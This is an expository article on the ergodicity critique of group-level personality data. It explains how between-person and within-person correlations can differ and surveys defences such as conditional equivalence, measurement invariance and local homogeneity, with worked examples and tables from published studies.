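# Defenses of group-level personality data against the ergodicity critique

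## What the ergodicity critique says about group-level personality data

Personality psychology relies mostly on comparisons between people. In a cross-sectional study, a researcher gives several hundred people a questionnaire once and tests whether those who score high on one trait also score high on another, such as whether kinder people are also more honest. The ergodicity critique is an objection to the inference people often draw from such results, that they describe how kindness and honesty vary together within any one person. According to the critique, this inference is valid only if everyone follows the same psychological process and that process stays the same over time, which is rarely true.

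The methodologist Peter Molenaar brought the thermodynamics term "ergodicity" into psychology, where it sharpened a much older division. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, trace one line of research to Wilhelm Wundt and other experimenters, who studied how the individual mind works, and another to Francis Galton and Charles Spearman, who studied how people differ. Trait research descends from the second line, and problems arise when psychologists use it to answer questions about how the individual mind works.

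A between-person association is how two characteristics go together across different people, while a within-person association is how they go together across occasions in one person. The two can have opposite signs. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) retell a typing example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*. People who type faster make fewer errors, because practised typists are both quick and accurate. Yet any one typist makes more errors when she types faster than usual. Researchers need time-series data, meaning many measurements of the same person, to see this second pattern, because a survey that measures each typist once can't show how her errors change with her speed.

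### Homogeneity and stationarity

A process is ergodic when its statistics across people at one time equal its statistics over time in each person. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) sets out the two conditions this requires.

A psychological process in a person is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its average level, do not change over time. A student's frustration while learning calculus is probably not stationary, because it will probably be higher on average in the early weeks than in the later ones. Few psychological processes, if any, are stationary over a whole life, though some may come close for a limited period.

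Homogeneity means that every person's process has the same means, variances and covariances. The requirement of equal means is easy to overlook, and Hamaker and Schuurman illustrate it with a hypothetical example. In a diary study, every participant becomes less anxious after a drink, by the same amount. But a survey of many people on one evening finds that those who drank more are more anxious. The participants differ only in how much they usually drink and how anxious they usually are, and these differences are enough to reverse the sign of the association.

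A trait score is roughly a person's usual level, so people who differ in personality have different means. Any population whose members differ in personality therefore fails the homogeneity condition, and no time series is needed to show this.

People can also differ in the process itself. Hamaker and Schuurman give an example, built on a 1993 study by Schmitz and Skinner, in which schoolchildren report how much control they feel over their work and how much effort they put in. For some children, feeling more control leads to more effort on the next task, while others relax and try less. A group study then has no single within-person association to recover, and a teacher who wanted to help would have to treat the two kinds of children differently.

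### Molenaar's conclusion

In a 2004 manifesto for the study of single persons, Molenaar used theorems on ergodic processes to argue that results about differences between people apply to the individual only when both conditions for ergodicity hold. He argued that psychological processes are very unlikely to meet these conditions. He concluded that psychometrics and statistical modelling "as we now know it in psychology are incomplete", since they lack the scientific study of the individual, and proposed using time-series analysis to study each person separately.

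Molenaar and Campbell later applied the argument to personality. The Big Five are five broad dimensions, such as extraversion, that psychologists use to describe how people differ. Psychologists derive such dimensions by factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlated answers. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, Molenaar and Campbell ran factor analyses on repeated Big Five questionnaires from single individuals, and the result counts as evidence against ergodicity. *Idiographic Traits*, a review of newer modelling work, reports that people have unique personality structures, which respond to situations and stay consistent over time in some people but not in others.

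The inference that worried Molenaar is common. In *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic*, Speelman, Parker and colleagues (2024) examined articles from three highly cited journals of clinical, educational and cognitive psychology. The vast majority of the articles applied group results to individuals without checking for ergodicity, most often in cognitive psychology. None of the three was a personality journal, and the researchers counted every unchecked inference as a fallacy, which is disputed.

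### How one survey mixes the two levels

A cross-sectional correlation mixes between-person and within-person associations. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation*, explain why by splitting a single score into two parts. Suppose typists average 60 words a minute, and one who usually types 80 types 75 on the day of the survey. Her score is 15 above the group average, which is the sum of +20, the difference between her usual speed and the group average, and −5, the difference between her speed that day and her usual speed. The survey measures only her speed that day, so it can't separate the two parts.

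Covariance, the unstandardised measure of how two variables move together, adds up in the same way:

total covariance = between-person covariance + average within-person covariance

The between-person term is the covariance of people's long-run averages. The within-person term is the covariance of each person's deviations from their own averages, averaged across people.

Take two traits, each with a total variance of 1. Half of that variance lies between people and half within them. Let the between-person correlation be 0.6 and the within-person correlation −0.2. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and every standard deviation here is the square root of 0.5, so:

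- between-person covariance: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- average within-person covariance: −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1
- total covariance: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

Because the total variances are 1, the correlation in a single cross-section is also 0.2. A researcher who sees only this number will report that the traits are weakly correlated. But the correlation between people's long-run averages is three times as strong, and the correlation over time within people is negative.

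The 0.2 also depends on how the variance is split between and within people. If 80% of the variance lay between people, the same two correlations would give 0.48 − 0.04 = 0.44. At 20%, they would give 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04. Hamaker and Hoekstra point out that the time frame of a question affects how much an answer reflects a passing state or an enduring feature, so a questionnaire about how someone generally is should be closer to the 80% case than one about how they feel right now. A trait questionnaire therefore measures the between-person association better, but its result is further from the within-person correlation of −0.2.

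Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, gives the general formula for the cross-sectional correlation, which is a weighted sum of the between-person and within-person correlations. Each weight is the square root of the product of the two variables' variance shares at that level, and the weights need not add up to one. Hamaker's companion page, *cross sectional correlation*, gives an example in which 10% of the variance of one variable and 90% of the variance of the other lie between people, so both weights are 0.3. If the between-person correlation is 0.5 and the within-person correlation is 0.32, the cross-sectional correlation is about 0.25, lower than either.

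The within-person correlation in the formula pools everyone's fluctuations, so it can differ from the average person-specific correlation. In Hamaker's example, half the population has a person-specific correlation of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, for an average of 0.5. But the people with the weaker correlation fluctuate more, so they count for more in the pool, and the pooled correlation is 0.32, a value that no one in the population has.

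### Six samples of repeated measurements

Fisher and colleagues ran the best-known test of how far group-level and individual-level results diverge in practice. They reanalysed six existing datasets in which the same people had repeatedly answered surveys or worn heart monitors. Each dataset forms a grid with one column per person and one row per occasion, so a correlation can be calculated down a column, for one person over time, or across a row, for the group on one occasion. In the first sample, they compared the correlations from 78 columns, averaging 130 observations each, with those from 78 randomly chosen rows of 78 people each.

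They kept the numbers of people and occasions roughly equal so that differences in statistical power would not drive the result. The largest sample was an exception, where they compared 535 time series with 85 cross-sections of 58 people.

The figures below come from the body of the paper because summaries of it are unreliable on sample sizes. The abstract gives a range of 87 to 94 participants, but none of the six samples falls in that range. A press account by Neuroskeptic, in *Psychology, Neuroscience*, gives 43 people for the first study, which includes the patients with depression or anxiety but not the 35 healthy controls. Each correlation below is an average, with the standard deviation of the correlations in brackets.

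| People analysed | Pair of variables | Person-specific correlations | Cross-sectional correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| 78 | Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| 78 | Fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| 69 | Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| 83 | Positive and negative mood | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
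| 63 | Positive and negative mood | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| 64 | Positive and negative mood | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| 535 | Positive and negative mood, low arousal | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| 535 | Positive and negative mood, high arousal | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

For 14 of the 15 variables, the mean over time within individuals did not differ significantly from the mean across people, and the gaps were 7% or less. Fisher and colleagues count the average within-person correlation as agreeing with the group correlation in four of the nine pairs and disagreeing in five. The disagreement for depressed mood and worry matters in the clinic because some researchers have used the strong group correlation to argue that depression and generalised anxiety belong in one class of disorders. Within individuals, that correlation averaged 0.40 and ranged from −0.11 in one person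 to 0.89 in another.

The headline result, a spread two to four times larger "within individuals", is easy to misread. It compares the standard deviation of the person-specific correlations, which measures how much people differ from each other, with the standard deviation of the cross-sectional correlations, which measures how much the group's correlation changes from one occasion to the next. The ratio ran from 2.09 to 4 and averaged 2.84, or 2.56 once the carry-over from one measurement to the next was removed. These are ratios of standard deviations, although the abstract calls them variances. Part of each spread is sampling error, a problem behind the objection in *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences* (Hamaker and Ryan, 2019). The "nearly eight times" in Neuroskeptic's account comes from the paper's separate comparison of the standard deviations of single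 variables.

Fisher and colleagues conclude from the ratio of about three that, even where the averages agree, a range expected from the group data to contain 99.7% of correlations contains only 68% of the individual ones. They also write that group findings generalise to persons *only* if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried reject this claim in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*.

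The study's evidence is indirect for personality research. The variables are moods, symptoms and heartbeats over days or weeks, and several samples are mostly or entirely psychiatric patients. The study is good evidence that a group correlation can be a poor guide to how one person's states vary together, but it did not test whether one trait score predicts another.

### Three uses of group data

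That last distinction decides how much of personality research the critique threatens, because people put group data to three different uses.

Prediction of standing means inferring a person's position on one trait from their position on another. For example, if we know that a stranger types fast, we should guess that she is accurate. In the worked example, a linear prediction places someone whose long-run level on one trait is one standard deviation above average at 0.6 standard deviations above average on the other. The typical error is large, at 0.8 standard deviations, but the between-person correlation is the right statistic for this prediction, and would be even if the two traits never moved together within any one person.

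How states vary together within one person is a separate question. Whether this typist makes more errors on her fast days is a question about her time series, and in the worked example the between-person correlation of 0.6 has the opposite sign from the within-person correlation.

Predicting the effect of a change means inferring how altering one of a person's traits would affect another. Borsboom and Haslbeck use the typing example here too. Forcing people to type faster produces more errors, yet fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because skill improves both speed and accuracy. A time series from one person does not settle the matter by itself. A typist may be both slower and less accurate on days when she is tired, so her own records would link speed with accuracy even though telling her to hurry would increase her errors.

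The critique applies directly to descriptions of one person's states. It also applies to predictions about the effect of a change when they are inferred directly from a between-person association, as when someone finds that kinder people are more honest and concludes that making a person kinder will make that person more honest. Differences between people can still provide evidence about such effects as part of a longer argument. Borsboom and Haslbeck give the example of smoking, which scientists identified as a cause of cancer largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers.

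The ergodicity critique mostly does not apply to predictions of where a person stands relative to others. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, accept that analyses of differences between people give information about the population. A guess about a stranger's honesty from her kindness uses that information and nothing about her inner workings. But the critique is often worded more broadly. Molenaar and Campbell add that such analyses "cannot be applied at" the level of the individual, outside rare cases, and a reader could easily take this to rule out the guess about the stranger as well. The theorems do not support that reading, because they concern whether the statistics of a population match those of one person's process over time, and the guess does not depend on such a match.

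## Why ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary

Using group data to describe how one person's states vary together requires some match between the group's statistics and hers. One defense of group data is that this match can fall far short of ergodicity. Ergodicity makes every statistic agree between the group and the person, but an inference about a person usually relies on only one or two of them. If the question is whether someone feels calmer on evenings when she drinks more, the group's slope linking drinks to anxiety has to match hers, but her average anxiety can be far from the group's.

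Evidence that a process is nonergodic shows that at least one statistic differs between the group and individual levels, but an inference from one level to the other may not use that statistic. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the example of height and weight. Taller people tend to be heavier, and a child who grows taller tends to get heavier too. A growing child's height is not stationary, so the process is not ergodic in Molenaar's sense. (The paper uses the word more loosely, for any two variables whose correlation is the same at both levels.) But if we infer from group data that a child who has grown taller has also gained weight, we will usually be right.

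Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings generalise to persons only if the process is ergodic. Whether that is true depends on what "generalise" means. In *Toward a unified framework for the study of between-person and within-person structures*, Voelkle, Brose and colleagues (2014) define full equivalence as agreement of all means, variances and covariances, for every person and on every occasion. This requires both homogeneity and stationarity, so if "generalise" means full equivalence, the "only if" is correct, though close to a restatement of the definition. If "generalise" means that a particular group finding also holds for a person, the claim is false, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove it.

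### One slope for three drinkers

Suppose three people average 1, 2 and 3 drinks an evening and 2, 4 and 6 points on an anxiety scale. Each has one drink fewer than usual on a third of evenings and one more on another third. For each person, one more drink lowers anxiety by 0.5 points.

| Person | Lighter evening | Usual evening | Heavier evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light drinker | 0 drinks, anxiety 2.5 | 1 drink, anxiety 2 | 2 drinks, anxiety 1.5 |
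| Moderate drinker | 1 drink, anxiety 4.5 | 2 drinks, anxiety 4 | 3 drinks, anxiety 3.5 |
| Heavy drinker | 2 drinks, anxiety 6.5 | 3 drinks, anxiety 6 | 4 drinks, anxiety 5.5 |

Now suppose a researcher surveys a large population on a single evening, and equal numbers of its members resemble each of these three. All nine combinations in the table turn up equally often, and the best-fitting straight line through them rises by 0.75 points of anxiety per drink. The slope between people's averages is +2, and the slope within each person is −0.5. The number of drinks varies as much between people as within them (the variance is 2/3 in both cases), so the two slopes get equal weight:

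(2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.75

The researcher would report that drinking goes with more anxiety, although the reverse is true of every person she surveyed.

If she had followed the same people for several weeks, she could have subtracted each person's averages from that person's scores. The three rows would then be identical, with anxiety half a point above its usual level after one drink fewer than usual and half a point below it after one drink more. The process is still nonergodic because the means differ, but the same slope, −0.5, applies to everyone.

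Hamaker and Schuurman imagine a diary study of drinking and anxiety that has the same structure, and they use it as a warning. But both sides can use the example, because it shows that a finding can hold for every member of a nonergodic population even when a raw cross-section gives the wrong sign for it.

### The letter of 2019

In their reply to Fisher and colleagues, Adolf and Fried treat ergodicity as a continuum rather than a choice between ergodic and nonergodic. Many processes fall between full agreement and none, and their group and individual levels agree once a researcher controls for how people differ or how the process changes. The letter calls this conditional equivalence, a term from Voelkle and colleagues. In the drinks example, the slopes agree only after the researcher subtracts each person's averages.

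Researchers can use a statistical model to control for such differences, including some that nobody measured directly. They can also control for them through study design. For example, random assignment in a drug trial balances the treated and untreated groups.

The letter also identifies instability over time as a problem, which Fisher and colleagues had treated less fully. States can vary differently within a day than between days. Someone may be calmest late in the evening, when she is most tired, but more anxious than usual on days when she is tired from morning on. Her records then contain two within-person associations between tiredness and anxiety, negative within days and positive between days, and an analysis that pools all her reports will describe neither. So even a time series from the right person can mislead a researcher who ignores its structure over time.

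In their letter, Adolf and Fried grant that unconditional ergodicity "is the exception in psychological data", and they note that Fisher and colleagues briefly acknowledge the continuum. Neither side, then, defends inferring a within-person slope directly from raw cross-sectional data. They disagree about how much controlling for differences can achieve, and Adolf and Fried make no general promise about that. How many differences a researcher must control for, and whether the conclusion is still meaningful afterwards, will depend on the phenomenon, the population and the time span.

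### How to test for conditional equivalence

Voelkle and colleagues begin with a measure of anxiety that combines reported nervousness, trembling and sweating. In the simplest case, all three signs are stronger in anxious people, and all three rise when a person becomes more anxious. But trembling is not a sign of anxiety in a patient with Parkinson's disease, and sweating is a poor sign on a hot day. If anxiety varies more among men than among women, the average variance fits neither group. Any of these differences breaks full equivalence between the group and individual levels, but the two levels may still agree once a researcher accounts for them.

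To test this, Voelkle and colleagues compare one person's time series with the cross-section from one occasion:

1. Choose a statistical model that can describe both sets of data, for instance one underlying factor that shows itself in three questionnaire items.
2. Sort the model's parameters into those that both levels should share, such as how strongly each item reflects the factor, and those that belong to one level only, such as a trend in one person's scores.
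3. Fit the model twice. In one version the shared parameters must take the same values at both levels, and in the other they may differ.
4. Compare the two versions with a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much better the second one fits. If the improvement is no larger than chance would produce, count the two structures as equivalent.
5. Repeat this for every pairing of a person with an occasion.

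A single mismatch refutes full equivalence, but the test has to be repeated on every pair to show how common mismatches are. The researchers also plot the results as a map, with people on one axis and occasions on the other. An unusual person appears as a stripe across all occasions, and an unusual day as a stripe across all people.

A parameter that belongs to one level can still affect the other, so some comparisons need algebra first. Suppose a person's scores have a variance of 1 and carry over from each day to the next with a coefficient of 0.8. The previous day's score then accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance, and only 0.36 is new each day. A cross-section doesn't include the previous day's scores, so its variance is the full 1. The 0.36 should therefore be compared with 1 × (1 − 0.64), which is also 0.36. Comparing it with the unadjusted 1 would wrongly suggest a mismatch.

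Voelkle and colleagues tried the method on simulated data for 100 people and 80 occasions, which gives 8,000 pairs. At their threshold, about 99% of pairs should count as equivalent when the two structures are the same, and 99.61% did in the undisturbed data. The researchers then added one disturbance at a time and tested the pairs with and without controlling for it.

| Disturbance | Pairs counted as equivalent, no control | Pairs counted as equivalent, with control |
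|---|---|---|
| Scores carry over to the next occasion | 85.23% | 99.24% |
| Two groups differ in variance | 62.66% | 98.92% |
| Everyone's average rises steadily | 9.77% | 99.07% |
| Everyone's average rises and falls in a cycle | 85.30% | 98.34% |

The method recovers hidden agreement when the researcher knows what is hiding it. But the column without controls shows that the test can miss real differences. In the simulation with two groups, the underlying factor had a variance of 4 in one group and 1 in the other, so the mixed sample's variance of about 2.5 matched no one's. All 8,000 pairs therefore contained a real difference, and the test failed to detect it in 63% of them. A pair may count as equivalent only because the test lacked the power to tell the structures apart.

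### Attentiveness and mood over 100 days

Voelkle and colleagues ran a test on real data from a study in which 101 adults aged 20 to 31 attended 100 daily sessions. At the start of each session, participants rated how attentive, interested and alert they felt from 0 to 7. Without any controls, the structure of these ratings was equivalent in 2 of 10,100 pairs.

Subtracting each person's average raised the share to 31%. When the researchers also allowed for carry-over from one session to the next, it rose to 42%. Analyzing men and women separately raised it to 53% for men and 54% for women. The map also showed that the first session was unusual, because most people reported being more attentive then than in later sessions.

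The gain of 11 or 12 percentage points from separating men and women is hard to interpret, because the separation also cut each cross-section from about 100 people to about 50. Smaller samples make real differences harder to detect, so part of the gain may come from sample size rather than sex differences.

Voelkle and colleagues compare their result to a glass that is half full or half empty. The overall share does not show how much participants differed. One woman's structure differed from the group's on all 100 occasions, mainly because two of her three ratings contained far more unexplained variation than other women's did. Another woman's structure was indistinguishable from the group's on almost every occasion. A clinician who had only the group results could not tell which of the two women she was treating. Even a perfect match would not show that the same causes operate within and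 between people, since different causes can produce the same pattern of correlations.

Brose, Voelkle and colleagues (2015) asked the same question about mood in *Differences in the Between-Person and Within-Person Structures of Affect*. They also had 101 younger adults give ratings in 100 daily sessions. The matching numbers and overlap in authors suggest that these were the same people, so the two results are probably not independent evidence. They dropped five items about negative feelings because the answers hardly varied over time. On the remaining items, the structure within persons diverged reliably from the structure between persons, more so in some people than in others.

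Brose and colleagues conclude that the two structures "are not equivalent" and that researchers should treat the two kinds of variation as distinct phenomena, although the paper's full title calls the differences "a matter of degree", which sounds like support for the continuum. For example, comparisons between people suggest that positive and negative feelings are independent of each other, but it would be wrong to assume this of a single person's moods.

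One finding that helps the defenders of group data is that well-being and stress predicted how far a person's structure departed from the group's. A researcher can ask about both in a single survey, so she might be able to estimate for whom the group's results are a safer guide, though she could still be far off about any one person.

The Ergodicity Information Index of Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen (2025) is a newer attempt to measure how far group results carry over to individuals. Hamaker and Schuurman read both this work and the study by Fisher and colleagues as evidence of some similarity across some people some of the time, with enough difference between individuals to rule out ergodicity.

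### What is left of a trait

Attentiveness and mood change from day to day, but personality traits are supposed to be stable, so conditional equivalence is much less useful for them.

In the attentiveness data, the control that helped most was subtracting each person's average. For a trait such as kindness, that average is roughly the trait score. After subtracting it, a researcher can only test whether people who are kinder than usual today are also more honest than usual today. If the two levels then agree, she has grounds for an inference about states, but not for treating the correlation between trait kindness and trait honesty as a description of any one person. In the drinks example, the subtraction removes the slope of +2 between people's usual levels, which is what a trait questionnaire would come closest to measuring.

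Voelkle and colleagues propose to define a trait as the variation that exists only between people, but they acknowledge that a score made up entirely of such variation leaves nothing to compare with the variation within a person. They also warn against controlling for too much. Everyone is genetically distinct, so controlling for each person's whole genetic make-up would remove all the differences between people, making any further test meaningless. Researchers therefore need a theory to decide in advance which few differences to remove.

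We also have a substantive reason to expect stable characteristics to behave differently within and between people. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports on people who practised mental tasks for about half a year. Their daily ups and downs reflect short-term processes, while the differences between them reflect a much longer history of dealing with many more kinds of task. Personality could work in the same way. A strict upbringing might make some people both kinder and more honest than others, but any one adult's upbringing is constant throughout her records, so it can't make her kindness and honesty rise and fall together.

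### How the critics answer

Some critics claim more than the theorems support. *Statistics is not measurement* concludes that because psychological phenomena are nonergodic, variation between individuals is "uninformative about" variation within them. This does not follow, because two quantities can differ and still be related. Voelkle and colleagues warn against the same confusion, writing that a lack of equivalence is not independence. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* likewise treats nonergodicity as ruling out inference between the two levels in either direction. The association between speed and accuracy, the paper's example, does reverse between levels, but that is not evidence that the association reverses for other pairs of variables.

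Hunter, Fisher and Geier (2024) make a better argument in *What ergodicity means for you*. (This is Zachary Fisher, not the Aaron Fisher who led the 2018 study and replied to the letter with Medaglia and Jeronimus in 2019.) The paper addresses the common arguments against heeding the critique and uses simulated examples, backed by analytic results, to illustrate that within-person processes are independent of between-person differences.

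In the drinks example, the cross-sectional slope depends on the three people's usual anxiety, even when the slope within each person stays at −0.5. When their usual anxiety is 2, 4 and 6, the cross-sectional slope is +0.75. It falls to 0 if those levels are 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and to −1.25 if they are 6, 4 and 2. A researcher who has only the cross-sectional slope can't work out the slope within each person unless she also knows how people's averages differ.

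This is a good answer to anyone who trusts a cross-section because a continuum exists, since a researcher with a single survey doesn't know where on the continuum her data lie. It is a weaker objection to conditional equivalence, which concerns what she can infer once she knows how people differ.

### Conditional equivalence without time series

In the attentiveness study, Voelkle and colleagues got that knowledge from the time series, using 100 days of ratings to calculate each person's average and estimate the carry-over between sessions. A study that gives each person a questionnaire only once provides neither, and a researcher who has a person's time series can calculate the within-person association directly, without group data. Voelkle and colleagues say their topic would be inconsequential if time and money were unlimited, because researchers would simply study whichever person interested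 them.

The objection is right about checking for conditional equivalence. It is weaker against relying on it, because a single survey can sometimes include the control that the inference needs. Suppose the survey asks people how much they usually drink as well as how much they drank tonight. In the example, the two answers determine anxiety exactly:

anxiety = 2.5 × usual drinks − 0.5 × drinks tonight

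A regression on both answers recovers the correct within-person slope for tonight's drinks, −0.5, from one evening's data. It would do so even if usual anxiety did not follow usual drinking so closely. But people would have to report their usual drinking accurately, and how much more or less than usual they drank that evening would have to be unrelated to how anxious they usually are. If they misremember their usual drinking, the estimate moves back towards +0.75.

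Even with perfect answers, this slope is an average. The regression would also give −0.5 if an extra drink lowered anxiety by 1.5 points in half the population and raised it by 0.5 in the other half, although no one's anxiety would then change by −0.5. The researcher needs repeated measurements to tell with any confidence whether the effect is the same for everyone.

Researchers could follow a small number of people closely, find out which controls make the within-person and between-person results agree, and apply those controls to a larger group that they survey once. Voelkle and colleagues suggest something similar when they note that researchers can predict one level from the other if they know how the two are related. But this also requires assuming that the people in the small group resemble those in the large one. As *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from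 between-person structures* points out, researchers developed the method for cross-sections taken from the same data as the time series. The attentiveness study used such cross-sections, and nearly half of its pairs still differed after every control.

Theory may also justify inferences from group data to individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck argue that if psychologists state a theory formally, they can work out what patterns it implies within a person and across people. Cross-sectional data can then be evidence for or against a theory of how the individual mind works, even though researchers don't infer the individual's process directly from the data.

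*Equilibrium Causal Models* describes a more specific route, for systems that settle into a resting state. Suppose each person's mood settles at a level that depends on how much sleep she regularly gets. If a survey captures these resting levels, comparing long and short sleepers can in principle show where one person's mood would settle if she permanently changed her sleeping habits. Asking how someone generally feels should suit this purpose better than asking about the past hour.

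Such a model is about long-term effects, so a psychologist could not use it to tell whether this person's mood is worse on the day after a bad night. The comparison would also mislead if something else, such as a stressful job, both shortened people's sleep and lowered their mood. Its result applies to a particular person only if sleep affects her mood the same way it affects the mood of the people in the survey. This still assumes that people are alike, but only in how the causes work, so their averages can differ by any amount.

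## Weaker conditions that support conclusions about individuals

People can share much less than a whole psychological process, and each kind of similarity supports different conclusions. If a questionnaire works the same way for everyone, researchers can compare people's scores. If regular sleep improves everyone's mood by different amounts, a psychologist can tell any client that it would improve hers, but not by how much. The conditions below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest.

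| Condition | What may still differ between people | What it allows us to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodicity | Nothing in the statistics of the process | Any statistic of the group is also the person's |
| Measurement invariance | Trait levels, how they change, and how traits move together | Equal trait levels lead to equal scores, apart from error |
| Local homogeneity | Trait levels and how they change | The share of people at a trait level who give an answer is each one's probability of giving it |
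| Common direction | The size of the effect | The effect has this sign in this person |
| A known majority | The size of the effect and, in a minority, its sign | The effect has this sign in most people, so probably in this one |

The order is only rough because measurement invariance and local homogeneity are about how answers reflect a trait, whereas a common direction is about effects. A questionnaire could measure drinking and anxiety equally well in everyone even if alcohol calmed half the population and upset the other half.

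### When a questionnaire works the same way for everyone

A test can measure two people in the same way even if they follow different processes. In *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014) show that this requires that, once we know a person's trait level, nothing else about her or the occasion helps us predict her answers. Two equally agreeable people should then answer alike, apart from random error, even if one of them cares more about making a good impression. The same applies to one person over time. The questionnaire is biased if a bad mood lowers her answers without making her less agreeable.

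In the simplest model, a single trait lies behind the answers to several items. Take one item, a daily rating of "sociable" from 1 to 7. For person *i* on day *t*, the model is:

yᵢₜ = τᵢ + λᵢηᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the answer and η is the person's extraversion that day. The intercept τ is the answer we expect when extraversion is at zero, and the loading λ is how much the answer rises with each unit of extraversion. The last term, ε, is random error with variance θᵢ. For a survey of many people on one day, the population model is:

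yᵢ = τ + ληᵢ + εᵢ

This model assumes the same intercept τ, loading λ and error variance θ for everyone. It describes how each person's answers reflect their extraversion only if their own values, τᵢ, λᵢ and θᵢ, equal τ, λ and θ on every item and every day.

Each equality rules out a different problem. If loadings differ, the same rise in extraversion changes one person's answers more than another's. If intercepts differ, two equally extraverted people give different answers, and the gap looks like a difference in extraversion. If error variances differ, one person's answers are noisier than another's.

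None of this limits how extraversion itself behaves from day to day. A simple model of its course is:

ηᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢηᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + ζᵢₜ

The coefficient βᵢ is the carry-over from the previous day, αᵢ helps set the person's usual level, and ζᵢₜ is whatever is new that day. Measurement invariance allows all three to differ between people. Suppose τ is 4 and λ is 1 for two people whose usual extraversion is zero, but β is 0.8 for the first and 0 for the second. On a day when both are one unit above their usual level, we expect both to answer 5. The next day we expect 4.8 from the first person and 4 from the second. Similarly, kindness and honesty could rise and fall together in one person and move in opposite directions in another, even if the questionnaire measured both traits equally well in each.

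Without measurement invariance, a researcher can't tell whether two people's traits behave differently or the people only use the questionnaire differently. But measurement invariance doesn't establish the within-person association that the ergodicity critique is about.

Adolf and colleagues tried the test on data from 22 students who had rated themselves on 30 adjectives on 90 successive days. They picked three students whose answers were roughly normally distributed and showed no obvious trend, and used six adjectives for extraversion and six for agreeableness. They compared the students in pairs, requiring more and more of the measurement model to be equal, and assessed each version with AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that weigh a model's fit against its complexity. In all three pairs, both criteria were best with equal loadings and worsened when the intercepts also had to be equal.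 For one pair, the BIC (lower is better) was 2,942 when no values had to be equal, 2,913 with equal loadings, 3,044 when the intercepts also had to be equal, and 3,056 when the error variances did too.

The students also differed in how their traits on one day affected later days. In one student, neither trait carried over from one day to the next. In another, only agreeableness did. In the third, each trait affected both itself and the other over the following two days.

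This is thin evidence that loadings are equal in general. The study compared only three selected people, equal loadings improved the AIC by only 3 to 7 points, and one student's answers to the agreeableness items were barely consistent with one another. The failure of equal intercepts matters more for personality research, because ranking people by their scores requires that equally extraverted people give equal answers. According to Adolf and colleagues, researchers can compare these students only in how their states vary, which is nearly the opposite of how psychologists normally use a trait questionnaire.

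Adolf and colleagues concede that even this weaker form of equivalence may be too strict. If a test for it fails because only a few items are biased, a researcher may still be able to rely on the others. If a known characteristic such as mood explains the bias, she can control for it. This is a case of the conditional equivalence that Adolf and Fried defend.

### When a group's percentage is each person's probability

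Many questionnaires ask yes-or-no questions, and a model of the answers gives probabilities. Suppose 70% of people at a certain level of dominance agree that they like to be in charge. Each of them might have a 70% chance of agreeing on any given occasion, or 70% might always agree and 30% might never agree. A single survey would give the same percentage in both cases.

Ellis and van den Wollenberg (1993), in *Local Homogeneity in Latent Trait Models*, define local homogeneity as the condition that each person's own probability of giving an answer equals the model's probability for her trait level. An ordinary latent trait model, which explains answers by an unobserved trait, does not imply this condition, no matter how well it fits the population.

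Ellis and van den Wollenberg add it to three more familiar assumptions: a single trait lies behind the answers, answers to different items are independent among people with the same trait level, and the chance of agreeing never falls as the trait rises. A population can satisfy all three even if each person's answers are fixed. If those answers are unrelated from one item to the next among people at the same level of dominance, the survey data will look exactly as the model requires, although nobody has a 70% chance of agreeing.

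A survey can check some consequences of local homogeneity. Ellis and van den Wollenberg prove that local homogeneity is equivalent to the model holding unchanged in every subpopulation. It does not hold when people have fixed answers, because the agreement rate among those who always agree is 100%, while the model predicts 70% at their level of dominance. If a researcher finds that 80% of men at that level agree but only 60% of women, she knows that the overall figure is not everyone's probability of agreeing. If men and women agree equally often, she learns less, because people with fixed answers may be equally common in both groups.

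Ellis and van den Wollenberg also show that, for yes-or-no items, the full model requires exactly two conditions. A person's answer to one item must not affect their answer to another, and no two items may be negatively associated in any subpopulation. To confirm the second condition, a researcher would have to examine every subpopulation, including those she can't identify, so cross-sectional data can refute local homogeneity but can't establish it.

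If local homogeneity holds, a psychologist can turn the model's 70% into a statement about one client's chance of agreeing. She can also rule out item bias and put people who answered different but overlapping sets of items on one scale. Adolf and colleagues treat local homogeneity as amounting to measurement invariance. Both conditions have the same limit, because knowing a person's probability of agreeing at her present level of dominance isn't enough to predict how that level will change.

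### Effects that share a direction

Often a person only needs to know whether something will help or harm her. If an effect has the same sign in everyone, the average effect has the same sign as hers, however much its size varies between people.

The argument needs evidence that the average effect is positive and that everyone's effect has the same sign. A randomised experiment can show that the average is positive even if it measures each participant only once, because the difference between the treated and untreated groups estimates the average effect. But a mix of positive and negative effects can produce the same average, as in the drinks example.

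Knowing how an effect comes about can sometimes support conclusions about individuals. We don't need to time every driver to believe that alcohol slows reactions. Few claims about personality rest on a mechanism we understand so well, so researchers usually need to measure many people repeatedly and test statistically whether the direction of the effect really differs between them.

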